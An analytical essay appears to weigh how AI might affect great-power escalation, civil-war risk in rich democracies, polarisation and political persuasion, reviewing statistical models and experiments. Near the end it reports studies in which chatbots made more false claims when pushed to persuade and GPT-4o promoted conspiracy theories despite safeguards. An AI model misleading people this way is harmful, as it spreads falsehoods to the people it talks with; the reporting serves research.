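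Kempkey and colleagues argue that the superpowers managed a high risk well, but some of their evidence is weak. They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but such false alarms can happen without a proxy war. They also cite a study in which great powers' promises to defend an ally failed to deter an attacker in 41 percent of 58 cases, though many of those cases predate nuclear weapons.

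The record alone can't settle the matter. With the first set of invented numbers above, each war that has great powers on opposite sides has a 0.5 percent chance of becoming a great-power war. With the second set, the chance is 1.2 percent. The chance that none of forty such wars would escalate that far is 82 percent in the first case and 62 percent in the second, so a record with no such escalation would be unsurprising either way.

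During the Korean War, the United States and the Soviet Union both tried to keep the fighting from spreading. Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones, and Washington kept quiet to avoid pressure for a wider war. When two American jets attacked a Soviet airfield by mistake in October 1950, the United States admitted the error and offered to pay for the damage. Truman dismissed General MacArthur, who wanted to extend the war into China. Both superpowers feared that a direct fight would turn nuclear, and they had time to look for ways to avoid escalation. AI does not remove that fear unless it lets one side destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they can be used.

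AI could weaken the deniability that has let patrons ignore clashes in smaller wars. In February 2018, American forces in Syria killed many Russian mercenaries who were attacking a base. Russian officers had told the Americans that none of their troops were involved, and Moscow let the matter drop. A patron that uses AI to choose its ally's targets can't deny involvement so easily. The US military reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen. If Russia or China did the same for a country at war with American forces, Washington could reasonably hold it responsible for the resulting strikes.

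Weapons without crews have the opposite effect. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a pilot had died, he would have found it much harder to hold back.

Speed is the most serious worry where the forces of two great powers operate close together. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that trading algorithms can crash a stock market before anyone reacts. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, but war has no equivalent. Armies may still feel they have to match a faster enemy. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, argues that Ukraine would lose if it kept people involved in every decision while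 Russia did not.

Scharre expects fighting at that speed along a whole front to be decades away. Even then, a clash between two drone swarms would not force a president to launch anything, and leaders could still spend hours deciding what to do. The danger is that by the time they decided, the machines would have done much more damage than two lost pilots could in 1950.

Scharre also notes that commanders can tell a soldier to defend himself without starting a war and trust him to work out what that means. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences as well. Some limits are simpler, such as a border, which programmers can write into a drone's software. MacArthur campaigned to cross a border and a drone will not, but jamming or a faulty map could still send it to the wrong side.

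## Models that predict civil war, applied to rich democracies

Civil wars broke out 127 times between 1945 and 1999. Only two were in the West, not counting the wars that European empires fought in their colonies. Two scholars have nevertheless warned that Western countries are now at risk of civil war. Barbara Walter, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued this about the United States in her book *How Civil Wars Start* (2022). David Betz, a professor of war studies at King's College London, makes a much stronger claim about Britain, France and their neighbours. Both rely on statistical studies of past civil wars, nearly all of them in poorer countries, so their arguments depend heavily on whether those findings apply to rich ones.

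### Poverty, terrain and weak states

The count of 127 civil wars comes from *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin 2003), a study of 161 countries. It counts a conflict as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year on average, with at least 100 deaths on each side. That is a lower threshold than 1,000 battle deaths in a single year. The data cover 6,610 country-years (one country observed for one year), so 1.92 wars began per 100 country-years.

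They then estimated how much each feature of a country changes the odds of war when its other features stay the same. For a country that is otherwise typical, these are the chances of a civil war starting within ten years:

| Feature | Safer country | Riskier country |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head (1985 dollars) | 1% at $9,505 | 18% at $573 |
| Population | 6.4% at 1.4 million | 16.4% at 56.3 million |
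| Mountains | 6.5% with none | 13.2% if they cover about half the country |
| Oil | 10% if not an oil exporter | 21% if fuel is over a third of exports |

New states also had about five times the usual odds of civil war in their first two years. Fearon and Laitin found no clear effect of ethnic diversity once they compared countries with similar incomes. Diverse countries had more civil wars, but they were also poorer. Inequality, discrimination against minority languages and religions, and a lack of democracy didn't predict civil war either.

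Fearon and Laitin argue that grievances are more common than the conditions for a successful insurgency. Rebels usually start out very weak. In the manuscript of their paper (2002), they put the number of active fighters in many of these wars in the hundreds or low thousands. A government that knew who the rebels were and where to find them could defeat them fairly easily, so rebels need places to hide and neighbours who are afraid to inform on them. On this view, income matters mainly because rich states have better police and armies, and more roads.

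Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, also found that opportunity matters more than grievance. For wars between 1960 and 1999, measures such as political rights and ethnic division explained little, while economic measures explained considerably more. Their best-known result is that the risk of war was highest in countries where exports of primary commodities made up about a third of GDP. They suggested that rebels have more to loot as these exports grow, but that beyond this level the government earns enough to defend itself. Fearon and Laitin didn't find this pattern in their own data. They pointed out that most of these exports are cash crops and oil, which are hard for rebels to sell without controlling the ports. Collier and two co-authors (2009) later described their new paper on the subject as "replicating, overturning, and extending" the earlier results.

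Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but this doesn't prove that a country becomes safer as it gets richer. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War*, a working paper from the United Nations University, controls for each country's fixed characteristics and for worldwide changes from year to year. With these controls, the average effect of income disappears, except in sub-Saharan Africa. Lasting traits such as good institutions may make some countries both rich and peaceful. If so, a recession in a country like Germany would be less dangerous than the table implies.

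### Groups shut out of power

Measures of ethnic diversity can miss the grievances that matter most. The usual index is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different ethnic groups. If a country has two groups of equal size, the index is 0.5 whether the groups share cabinet posts or one group holds them all.

In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min tracked which politically relevant ethnic groups around the world had a share of executive power from 1946 to 2005. Groups excluded from power were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost it, were large or had fought before. A related study, *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011), combined maps of where groups live with estimates of local wealth. In very unequal societies, both the richest and the poorest groups fought more often than groups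 with close to average wealth for their country.

These results contradict Fearon and Laitin less than they seem to, because state weakness may explain which countries have civil wars, and exclusion may explain which groups in those countries fight. But the results do undermine the claim that grievances are irrelevant. Betz strongly emphasizes the loss of power, which he and Walter call "downgrading".

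### The Political Instability Task Force

Fearon and Laitin wanted to explain civil wars, while the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA, wanted to predict them. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates et al., 2010) describes the task force's best-known model, which forecasts instability two years ahead.

Instability is rare, so the team borrowed a method from medicine. They compared each of 117 outbreaks with three countries from the same region that had stayed stable around the same time. After testing many variables, they kept only four: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and severe state discrimination against a minority. With these, they correctly classified about 80 percent of both the outbreaks and the stable cases.

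Regime type was by far the most powerful predictor. The odds of civil war were highest in partial democracies with factionalism, meaning countries with competitive but flawed politics in which rival blocs refuse to compromise and the winner takes everything. The paper's examples include Thailand before its 2006 coup. These countries had 28.5 times the odds of full autocracies. Full democracies had 1.7 times the odds of full autocracies, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The odds in a factional partial democracy were therefore about 16 times those in a full democracy. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 28.5 figure runs from about 7 to 118.

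The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the people who rate regimes treat low-level violence as a sign of factionalism, so the model partly uses violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and unrest, which barely changed the results. That is a good answer, although raters who know what later happened in a country may still be more likely to see factions there.

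"Instability" also includes much besides civil war. Of the 141 episodes the team identified between 1955 and 2003, 44 consisted only of an abrupt change of regime, usually from democracy towards authoritarian rule and often with little bloodshed. Factional partial democracies were even more prone to these changes, with odds about 45 times those of full democracies. If the United States is now a factional partial democracy, it is more likely to lose its democracy than to have a civil war.

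### Why most warnings are false alarms

Because outbreaks of civil war are rare, most of a model's warnings can be false alarms even if it has an 80 percent success rate. Suppose that 2 percent of countries see an outbreak in a given year, and that a model is right 80 percent of the time about both outbreaks and quiet years. In 1,000 country-years, it will correctly predict 16 of the 20 outbreaks and raise false alarms in 196 of the 980 quiet years. Only 16 of its 212 warnings, or 7.5 percent, will be followed by an outbreak.

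The task force's results look better because a quarter of the cases in its sample were outbreaks, compared with 1.9 percent of all country-years. In the sample, 87 percent of the cases the model ranked in the riskiest tenth went on to have an outbreak. Adding back the stable years left out of the sample would lower this to about 28 percent.

A warning like this can still help an aid agency decide where to send mediators, even though a country on the list will probably stay at peace. In the example, a warning raises the estimated risk from 2 to 7.5 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.5 percent.

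Newer systems are also much worse at forecasting new wars in peaceful countries than at forecasting continuing ones. ViEWS, which researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in state-based conflict up to three years ahead. Such systems predict well where there will be fighting, mainly because wars last a long time. According to Fearon and Laitin, 25 countries were at war in 1999, and in an average year about two wars started and two ended. A forecaster who predicted no change in any country would have been wrong about only four of the 161 countries in a typical year, but would have missed every new war. To address this problem, the ViEWS team asked entrants in its 2020 forecasting contest to predict changes in the number of deaths.

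The patterns also change over time. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) retested the task force's model and found that its accuracy had peaked between 1995 and 2004, the same years its creators had used to test it. It did relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings, which took place in autocracies, were only part of the reason. If a model can lose its accuracy within a few years in the countries it was made for, there is little reason to trust it in rich democracies, where there have been almost no civil wars to test it on.

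### Walter and the American regime score

Walter served on the task force, which did not assess the United States, so she applied its findings to her own country. She stresses two warning signs: a regime between democracy and autocracy, and political parties organised around race, religion or ethnicity. She puts the risk of civil war in countries with both at just under 4 percent a year. She argues that groups losing a dominant position are the most likely to start a civil war, and she expects a modern American one to look like a guerrilla campaign or a series of terrorist attacks rather than large battles like Gettysburg.

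The first sign is based on the Polity project's scores, which run from −10 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy, with anything from −5 to 5 classed as in between. Polity lowered the United States to 5 at the end of 2020, when Donald Trump was refusing to accept his election defeat, and raised it to 8 the following year. In 2025 it lowered the score to 0, citing the removal of legal limits on the president. Other ratings have fallen less steeply. In Bright Line Watch's surveys of American political scientists, the average rating of the country's democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025.

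How much a lower score raises the risk of civil war depends heavily on which study is used. Between 1945 and 1999, the West's roughly 20 countries had two civil wars, a rate of 0.18 percent per country per year, which is a tenth of the world average. Goldstone and colleagues' results imply that becoming a factional partial democracy multiplies the odds by 16, which would raise the annual risk to about 3 percent, close to Walter's figure. Fearon and Laitin also found a higher risk in regimes between democracy and autocracy, but only about 50 percent higher than in democracies, which would raise the annual risk to 0.27 percent. Over ten years, the chance of civil war would be 26 percent by the first estimate and less than 3 percent by the second.

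Part of the gap arises because Fearon and Laitin grouped all in-between regimes together, while the task force separated out the factional ones. But the task force listed all members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries, as examples of full democracies. It therefore had almost no evidence about what happens when a rich country becomes a factional partial democracy. The multiplier of 16 comes mostly from much poorer countries, where the state was often already weak. The lower estimate seems more accurate, though nobody can be confident with so few precedents.

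Older cases are less reassuring. Civil wars began in the United States in 1861, when it was one of the world's richest countries, and in Spain in 1936. But both countries were poor by today's standards. American income per head in 1860 was roughly that of the median country in Fearon and Laitin's data.

### Betz's 87 percent

In *Civil War Comes to the West*, Betz (2023) accepts that rich and stable countries have rarely had civil wars. He argues that Western countries no longer have the wealth, stability and trust in politics that used to protect them. He expects the fighting to follow ethnic lines and to set the countryside against more diverse cities, with rural attackers cutting off the cities' gas, electricity and food.

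In *Civil War Comes to the West, Part II*, Betz (2025) assumes that each country faces Walter's 4 percent annual risk of civil war. The chance that a country avoids civil war for five years is then 0.96 to the power of 5, or 81.5 percent, which leaves an 18.5 percent chance of war. For ten countries, the chance that all of them avoid it for five years is 0.96 to the power of 50, or 13 percent. He concludes that there is an 87 percent chance of civil war in at least one of them within five years. City Journal has since repeated this figure.

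The multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the 4 percent:

| Annual risk in each country | War in a given country within five years | War in at least one of ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (Betz) | 18.5% | 87% |
| 2% (Betz's more cautious figure) | 9.6% | 64% |
| 0.18% (the West, 1945–1999) | 0.9% | 8.7% |

Two wars are too few to give a precise rate, and the true rate for the West could plausibly be three or four times higher. Even then, the chance for ten countries would be only about 24 to 31 percent.

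Betz applies the 4 percent to a country if a prominent person there has warned of serious unrest. He says his appendix contains fifteen examples, but it lists twenty. Most of the warnings come from anti-immigration politicians, such as Nigel Farage, Geert Wilders and Viktor Orbán, who stand to gain votes by giving them. But the 4 percent is for countries with a particular kind of regime and party system, and Betz doesn't show that Denmark or Switzerland has either. Each country he adds raises his estimate of the chance of civil war, and using all twenty would bring it to 98 percent.

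The calculation also treats the countries as independent, but Betz says that they share the same problems and that a war in one could spread to others. If either all of them or none of them had a war, the chance of at least one war would be the same as for a single country, 18.5 percent. With weaker links, the chance would fall between that figure and the one for independent countries. For the same risk per country, stronger links make it less likely that any war breaks out, but more likely that one war is accompanied by others.

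He then assumes that a war has a 50 percent chance of spreading, and estimates a 60 percent chance that it will start in one of the ten countries and spread to all the others. Half of 87 percent is about 44 percent, and he gives no other step that would lead to 60 percent.

A fairer estimate would allow for doubt about which rate applies. Someone who gives Betz a 10 percent chance of being right about the 4 percent rate, and otherwise uses the historical rate, should put the probability of civil war in at least one of the ten countries at about 17 percent. About half of that comes from the possibility that Betz is right. His argument therefore deserves some attention even from people who think he is probably wrong, but it doesn't justify his advice that Western generals treat all their other work as secondary.

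David Betz called civil war "inevitable in the long term" in an interview with Moos (2025). This is true of any country whose annual risk is constant and above zero. At 0.18 percent a year, the chance of at least one civil war would take about 380 years to reach one half.

### Wealth, state capacity and a loyal army

Critics reply that the West still has the conditions that prevent civil wars. CSIS's *Is the United States Headed Toward a Civil War?* says that research tends not to treat polarisation as a main cause, and that the United States has a strong economy, a capable government and military, and no group trying to break away. Fearon and Laitin found the richest fifth of countries "practically immune", whatever their ethnic make-up. Britain is still in that fifth despite years of slow growth.

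The evidence is also against Betz on ethnicity. He believes the most dangerous mix is a large majority living beside smaller minorities. Fearon and Laitin tested a version of this idea and found no increase in the risk of civil war in countries with an ethnic majority and a minority of at least 8 percent. The findings of Cederman and his co-authors also give his view little support, because they concern groups whose leaders have lost their place in government, as Iraq's Sunni Arabs did after the American invasion of 2003. White Europeans still fill most of the seats in every European cabinet, though they may feel that they have lost status.

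Betz's argument about infrastructure is stronger. Britain's 24 gas compression stations are mostly in semi-rural places and protected by little more than a fence. But a few saboteurs can damage a pipeline without starting a civil war, which requires an organised group that can keep fighting the state after the police start looking for it. Betz also mentions the fire at an electrical substation that closed Heathrow Airport in March 2025, which counterterrorism police were still investigating when he wrote. They found no sign of a crime, and an official review blamed moisture in a transformer.

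The critics' argument depends on the state holding together. Goldstone and colleagues think that a united and competent government can defeat any insurgency, and that rebels succeed when the elite is divided. Even a well-equipped army can't protect a government if half of it joins the other side. In 1861 more than a quarter of the US Army's officers left to join the Confederacy. Today's American forces recruit nationally and don't belong to individual states, except for the National Guard, which governors normally command. If governors and the president gave the Guard opposing orders during a disputed election, that would be a more serious warning sign than any change in average incomes.

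*Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* finds that long-established democracies can also have factional conflict, but that their disruptions have been shorter and less violent. Northern Ireland is the closest example to what Betz fears. Its conflict killed about 3,500 people over three decades, enough to count as a civil war under Fearon and Laitin's definition. Nearly 500 people died in its worst year, 1972, less than half the number the stricter definition requires. Betz calculates that the same level of violence across Britain would kill about 23,300 people a year, but the violence in Northern Ireland never spread to the rest of the United Kingdom at anything like that rate.

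### American violence and the surveys

Political violence in the United States has become more visible. A gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024. In 2025 a man killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband, and another man shot and killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The Capitol Police investigated nearly 15,000 threats and other worrying communications aimed at members of Congress, their families and staff in 2025, up from about 9,500 in 2024.

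Deaths are still far below the level of a civil war. The Anti-Defamation League, which tracks extremism, counted 13 people killed by extremists in 2024. The country has also been through worse. The FBI recorded about 2,500 bombings over eighteen months in 1971 and 1972, mostly small ones, and the campaign faded within a few years. But assassinations could be more dangerous than their death toll suggests if they frighten moderate politicians out of public life or give a government an excuse to suppress its opponents.

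Surveys can overstate how much of the public is ready for violence. In a Marist poll for NPR and PBS in the autumn of 2025, 30 percent of Americans agreed that people may have to resort to violence to get the country back on track, up from 19 percent in April 2024. The question didn't specify the kind of violence or who would commit it. Somebody could agree while thinking of a riot or a revolution against a dictator, or because they expect violence and dread it.

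Careless answers also inflate survey estimates of support for political violence. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and colleagues examined this in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), using four survey experiments with 4,904 people that described specific crimes and checked whether respondents had paid attention. Earlier surveys had a median estimate of 18.5 percent support for partisan violence, but theirs was 2.9 percent. Nearly all respondents wanted the attackers charged.

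A small share of careless respondents can produce such a difference. Suppose 3 percent of attentive respondents support violence, and a fifth of the sample picks "yes" or "no" at random. Half of the careless group will say yes, which adds 10 percentage points. Measured support will be 12.4 percent, four times the true figure. But a constant share of careless respondents can't explain a rise from 19 to 30 percent on the same question. Americans have probably become more worried about violence, more tolerant of it, or both.

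Low support for violence also offers only limited reassurance. If 2.9 percent of American adults approve of a violent act, that is more than seven million people, and the insurgencies Fearon and Laitin studied often had only a few thousand fighters. The number of fighters has stayed low because very few of those who approve are willing to risk prison or death, and the police can find most of those who are. Opinion surveys provide little information about how many people would take that risk or how many of them the police could find.

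### Which predictors AI could change

AI could make insurgency much harder. Rebels depend on hiding, and software that combines camera footage, phone locations and bank records can find people in cities or mountains that once protected them. Wealthier governments could also afford better police. Both effects would lower the risk of civil war in Fearon and Laitin's account. Cheap drones and help with hacking would raise it by letting small groups do more damage. In a rich state, these changes would probably help the government more than the rebels, because rebels have to avoid detection every day and a single failure can be enough for the state to find them. A weak state that can't pay its soldiers may benefit much less from the same software.

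AI could raise or lower incomes. Fearon and Laitin estimate that $1,000 less income per head is associated with 41 percent greater odds of civil war. By this estimate, if a country with an income of $9,505 per head and a 1 percent risk over ten years lost a third of that income, its risk would rise to about 3 percent. The United States lost nearly as large a share of its income in the Great Depression and had no civil war. A sudden loss of jobs might have political effects that average income doesn't capture, but these models provide little evidence about them.

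AI could also make a rich country more like an oil exporter. Oil exporters had about twice the usual risk of civil war. Fearon and Laitin suggest that oil weakens states because rulers who can live off it have less need for a bureaucracy that reaches into society to collect taxes. Oil also makes control of the government a bigger prize. The same could happen if most of a government's revenue came from a handful of data centres. Norway shows that this isn't inevitable, since it had strong institutions before it found oil. The United States and Europe would start with the same advantage.

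Some predictors would become misleading if AI changed them. For example, AI could lead to better medicine that halves infant mortality, and the task force's model would show a lower risk. But infant mortality probably predicts instability because it reflects how well a government works, and a new drug wouldn't improve the government. Bowlsby and colleagues warn against treating a successful prediction as proof of a cause.

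Regime type and factionalism have the largest estimated effects, and they are also the factors that AI might change, through propaganda or by concentrating power. A leader who used AI to weaken courts and elections without gaining full control would move the country into the category with the highest estimated odds of civil war. A leader who used AI to crush all opposition would turn the country into a full autocracy, where the estimated odds are lowest. The risk of civil war would fall because rebellion would be hopeless, but civil war statistics would not include the government's killings of unarmed people.

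## Experiments on political polarisation and AI persuasion

In the Political Instability Task Force's model, the countries most prone to civil war were partial democracies whose rival blocs refused to compromise. Advocates of democracy fear that AI will deepen such divisions, as the Carnegie Endowment notes in a paper on AI and democracy. Experiments on this question mostly measure affective polarisation, meaning dislike and distrust of the other side's supporters, rather than disagreement over policy. AI could lead to civil war in this way only if feeds or chatbots made people more hostile and that hostility made some of them violent. Researchers have tested the first step much more thoroughly than the second.

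### Trends in twelve countries

Surveys usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In a country with two parties, the measure is the average rating people give their own party minus the average they give the other. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, extend it to countries with more parties by giving larger rivals more weight. For example, if a voter rates her own party at 80, a large rival at 40 and a small one at 20, the gaps are 40 and 60 points. If the large rival has three times as many supporters as the small one, her score is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45.

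By this measure, American polarisation doubled from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. Boxell and colleagues combined 149 surveys from twelve rich countries over about four decades and fitted a straight line to the results for each:

| Country | Change per decade (points) |
|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 |
| France | +2.6 |
| Denmark | +2.1 |
| Canada | +1.5 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 |
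| Japan | −0.3 |
| Australia | −0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 |
| Sweden | −3.0 |
| Germany | −3.7 |

Some of these trends rest on very few surveys; Switzerland's comes from six, and chance could explain it. But the falls in polarisation in Sweden and Germany are statistically significant, and people there got the internet and smartphones at about the same time as Americans. Countries where online news grew faster didn't polarise faster. Polarisation trends were most strongly associated with growing polarisation among politicians and a growing non-white share of the population. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2020), an earlier version covering nine countries, concluded that causes distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news and racial divisions, fit the pattern better than universal ones such as the internet.

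Since 2000, polarisation has risen in ten of the twelve countries, and the American trend is statistically distinguishable only from those of Australia, Norway and Germany. A shared cause is therefore more plausible for recent decades than for the whole period. Technology might also polarise people only where politicians are already hostile to each other, and a comparison of twelve countries can't rule that out. It does make it unlikely that the internet polarises every society that adopts it. The surveys end before chatbots became common.

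In the United States, nearly all of the change comes from growing dislike of the other party, whose ratings fell by 6.2 points per decade while people's ratings of their own party did not rise.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Before the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. In one experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some people saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of in the order set by the algorithm. In another, with about 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Other experiments removed reshared posts or political advertisements. The first results came out in 2023, and none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

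One objection is that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so even users who kept the standard feed weren't seeing Facebook as it normally worked. Another is that the changes tested were blunt, since a chronological feed removes some hostile posts and brings in others.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted hostile posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and gave each post one point for every attitude it expressed. Posts that scored at least 4 counted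 as polarising and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension for ten days. After three days without changes, the extension moved polarising posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, people who had seen fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Most participants hadn't noticed any change to their feed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

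Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that run from nearly zero to more than 4 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the rise in American partisan hostility, which is easy to misread as a reduction that would repeat every week. The effect must level off, perhaps very soon, because removing another 2.1 degrees of hostility with each week of a calmer feed would add up to about 110 degrees in a year, on a scale that has only 100.

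A longer experiment suggests that changing social media feeds can slightly reduce polarisation. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared the usual feeds with five alternatives. Two moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third showed posts that broke political stereotypes, a fourth showed political posts likely to interest both parties, and a fifth added news from reliable sources. On average, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. A broader index of affective polarisation fell by a tiny 0.027 standard deviations.

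The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones. Changing the feeds on phones too could have a larger effect. Such a change might also suit the platforms better than they expect, since participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X.

Nearly all of this research comes from the United States. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, which had a civil war in the 1990s, researchers paid people to stay off Facebook in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left then had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, especially if they lived among their own group. For some of them, Facebook may have been the main place where they met people from other groups. If so, a feed could increase hostility in one country but reduce it in another where people have little other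 contact across ethnic lines.

### Why short experiments can miss slow changes

The gap between the American parties grew by about 0.56 points a year, or 0.14 points in three months. Suppose Facebook had caused all of this growth, and leaving its algorithm only paused it. After three months, people with the new feed would be 0.14 points less polarised than the rest. Individual scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 27 points in 1978. If an experiment split 23,000 people evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 0.36 points, more than twice the effect. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones would reduce this error, but probably not enough to detect the effect.

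Experiments on individuals also leave the rest of society unchanged. If one person's feed becomes calmer, her friends, her newspaper and her member of Congress still respond to the old algorithm. Suppose that algorithm raises her hostility by 1 point through her own feed and by another 9 because politicians and journalists have learned that outrage gets attention. Changing her feed can remove only the 1 point, so the experiment will detect at most a tenth of the algorithm's total effect.

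Some effects may also be hard to undo. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and three co-authors randomly gave X users either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* reports that switching the algorithm on changed political attitudes on X, whereas switching it off on Meta's platforms had no measurable effect. According to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), the experiment on X involved nearly 5,000 people, and the algorithm moved their opinions in a conservative direction. The change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed, partly because they kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to follow. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss the effects it had already had. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation on X.

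The null results from Meta are therefore weak evidence about effects over decades, but this does not show that social media has polarised whole societies. Comparisons between countries are the main remaining check, and they give little support to the idea of a large effect everywhere.

### Chatbots as persuaders

A chatbot can answer a person's particular objections, which a feed can't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word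 message it had written, and 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to it remained a month later.

Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently after the initial stage. Bigger models and messages tailored to each voter, which many people had expected to be the main dangers, had smaller effects. Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and personal information about the user added less than half a point. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade best. With its help, a small open model that can run on a laptop became as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Restricting the largest commercial models would therefore not stop a determined political group from building a persuasive model.

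The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. It worked better than storytelling, moral appeals and techniques borrowed from door-to-door canvassing. But the models that made the most claims were also less accurate. About 81 percent of claims were accurate overall, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when it was told to provide information. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims.

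A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, the best of whom could win £1,000. The persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

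| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They came closer to matching it but still lost. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers forced the AI to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

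This suggests that AI's advantage comes more from how much it writes than from how cleverly it argues. The result should therefore be extended to other settings with care, because typing speed matters less in a televised debate or a conversation between old friends. Accuracy seems to matter worryingly little, since people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

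The persuasion also affected how much people donated. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a company that formerly raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared. If one adult in ten had a single conversation like this, a lasting shift of 1.9 points would move average opinion by 0.19 points on a 100-point scale. A campaign might still value these conversations shortly before a close election, when less of the effect would have faded, but it would have to get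 people to discuss policy for 15 minutes without paying them. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger lasting effect.

Changing people's opinions can bring them closer together or push them further apart. Suppose two groups' average support for a policy is 20 and 80. If each talks to an AI that argues the other side's case and moves it by 10 points, the gap narrows from 60 to 40. If each instead chooses an AI that reinforces its existing view by 10 points, the gap widens to 80. In both sets of experiments, the researchers chose which side the AI would argue. Outside the laboratory, people choose for themselves and can ask for a more agreeable chatbot. Neither study measured how people felt about the other side's supporters, so the evidence of persuasion doesn't show that AI makes people hate each other.

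### Conspiracy theories and common ground

The same abilities can weaken false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. It was much more durable than most of the opinion changes in the political experiments, perhaps because the AI answered each person's own evidence. In a later experiment, the method also worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

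In 2026, Costello and other colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people felt unsure about. It was about as good at creating belief as at reducing it, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. But the model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when it was also told to use only accurate information, so the truth does seem to have an advantage if whoever runs the chatbot insists on accuracy.

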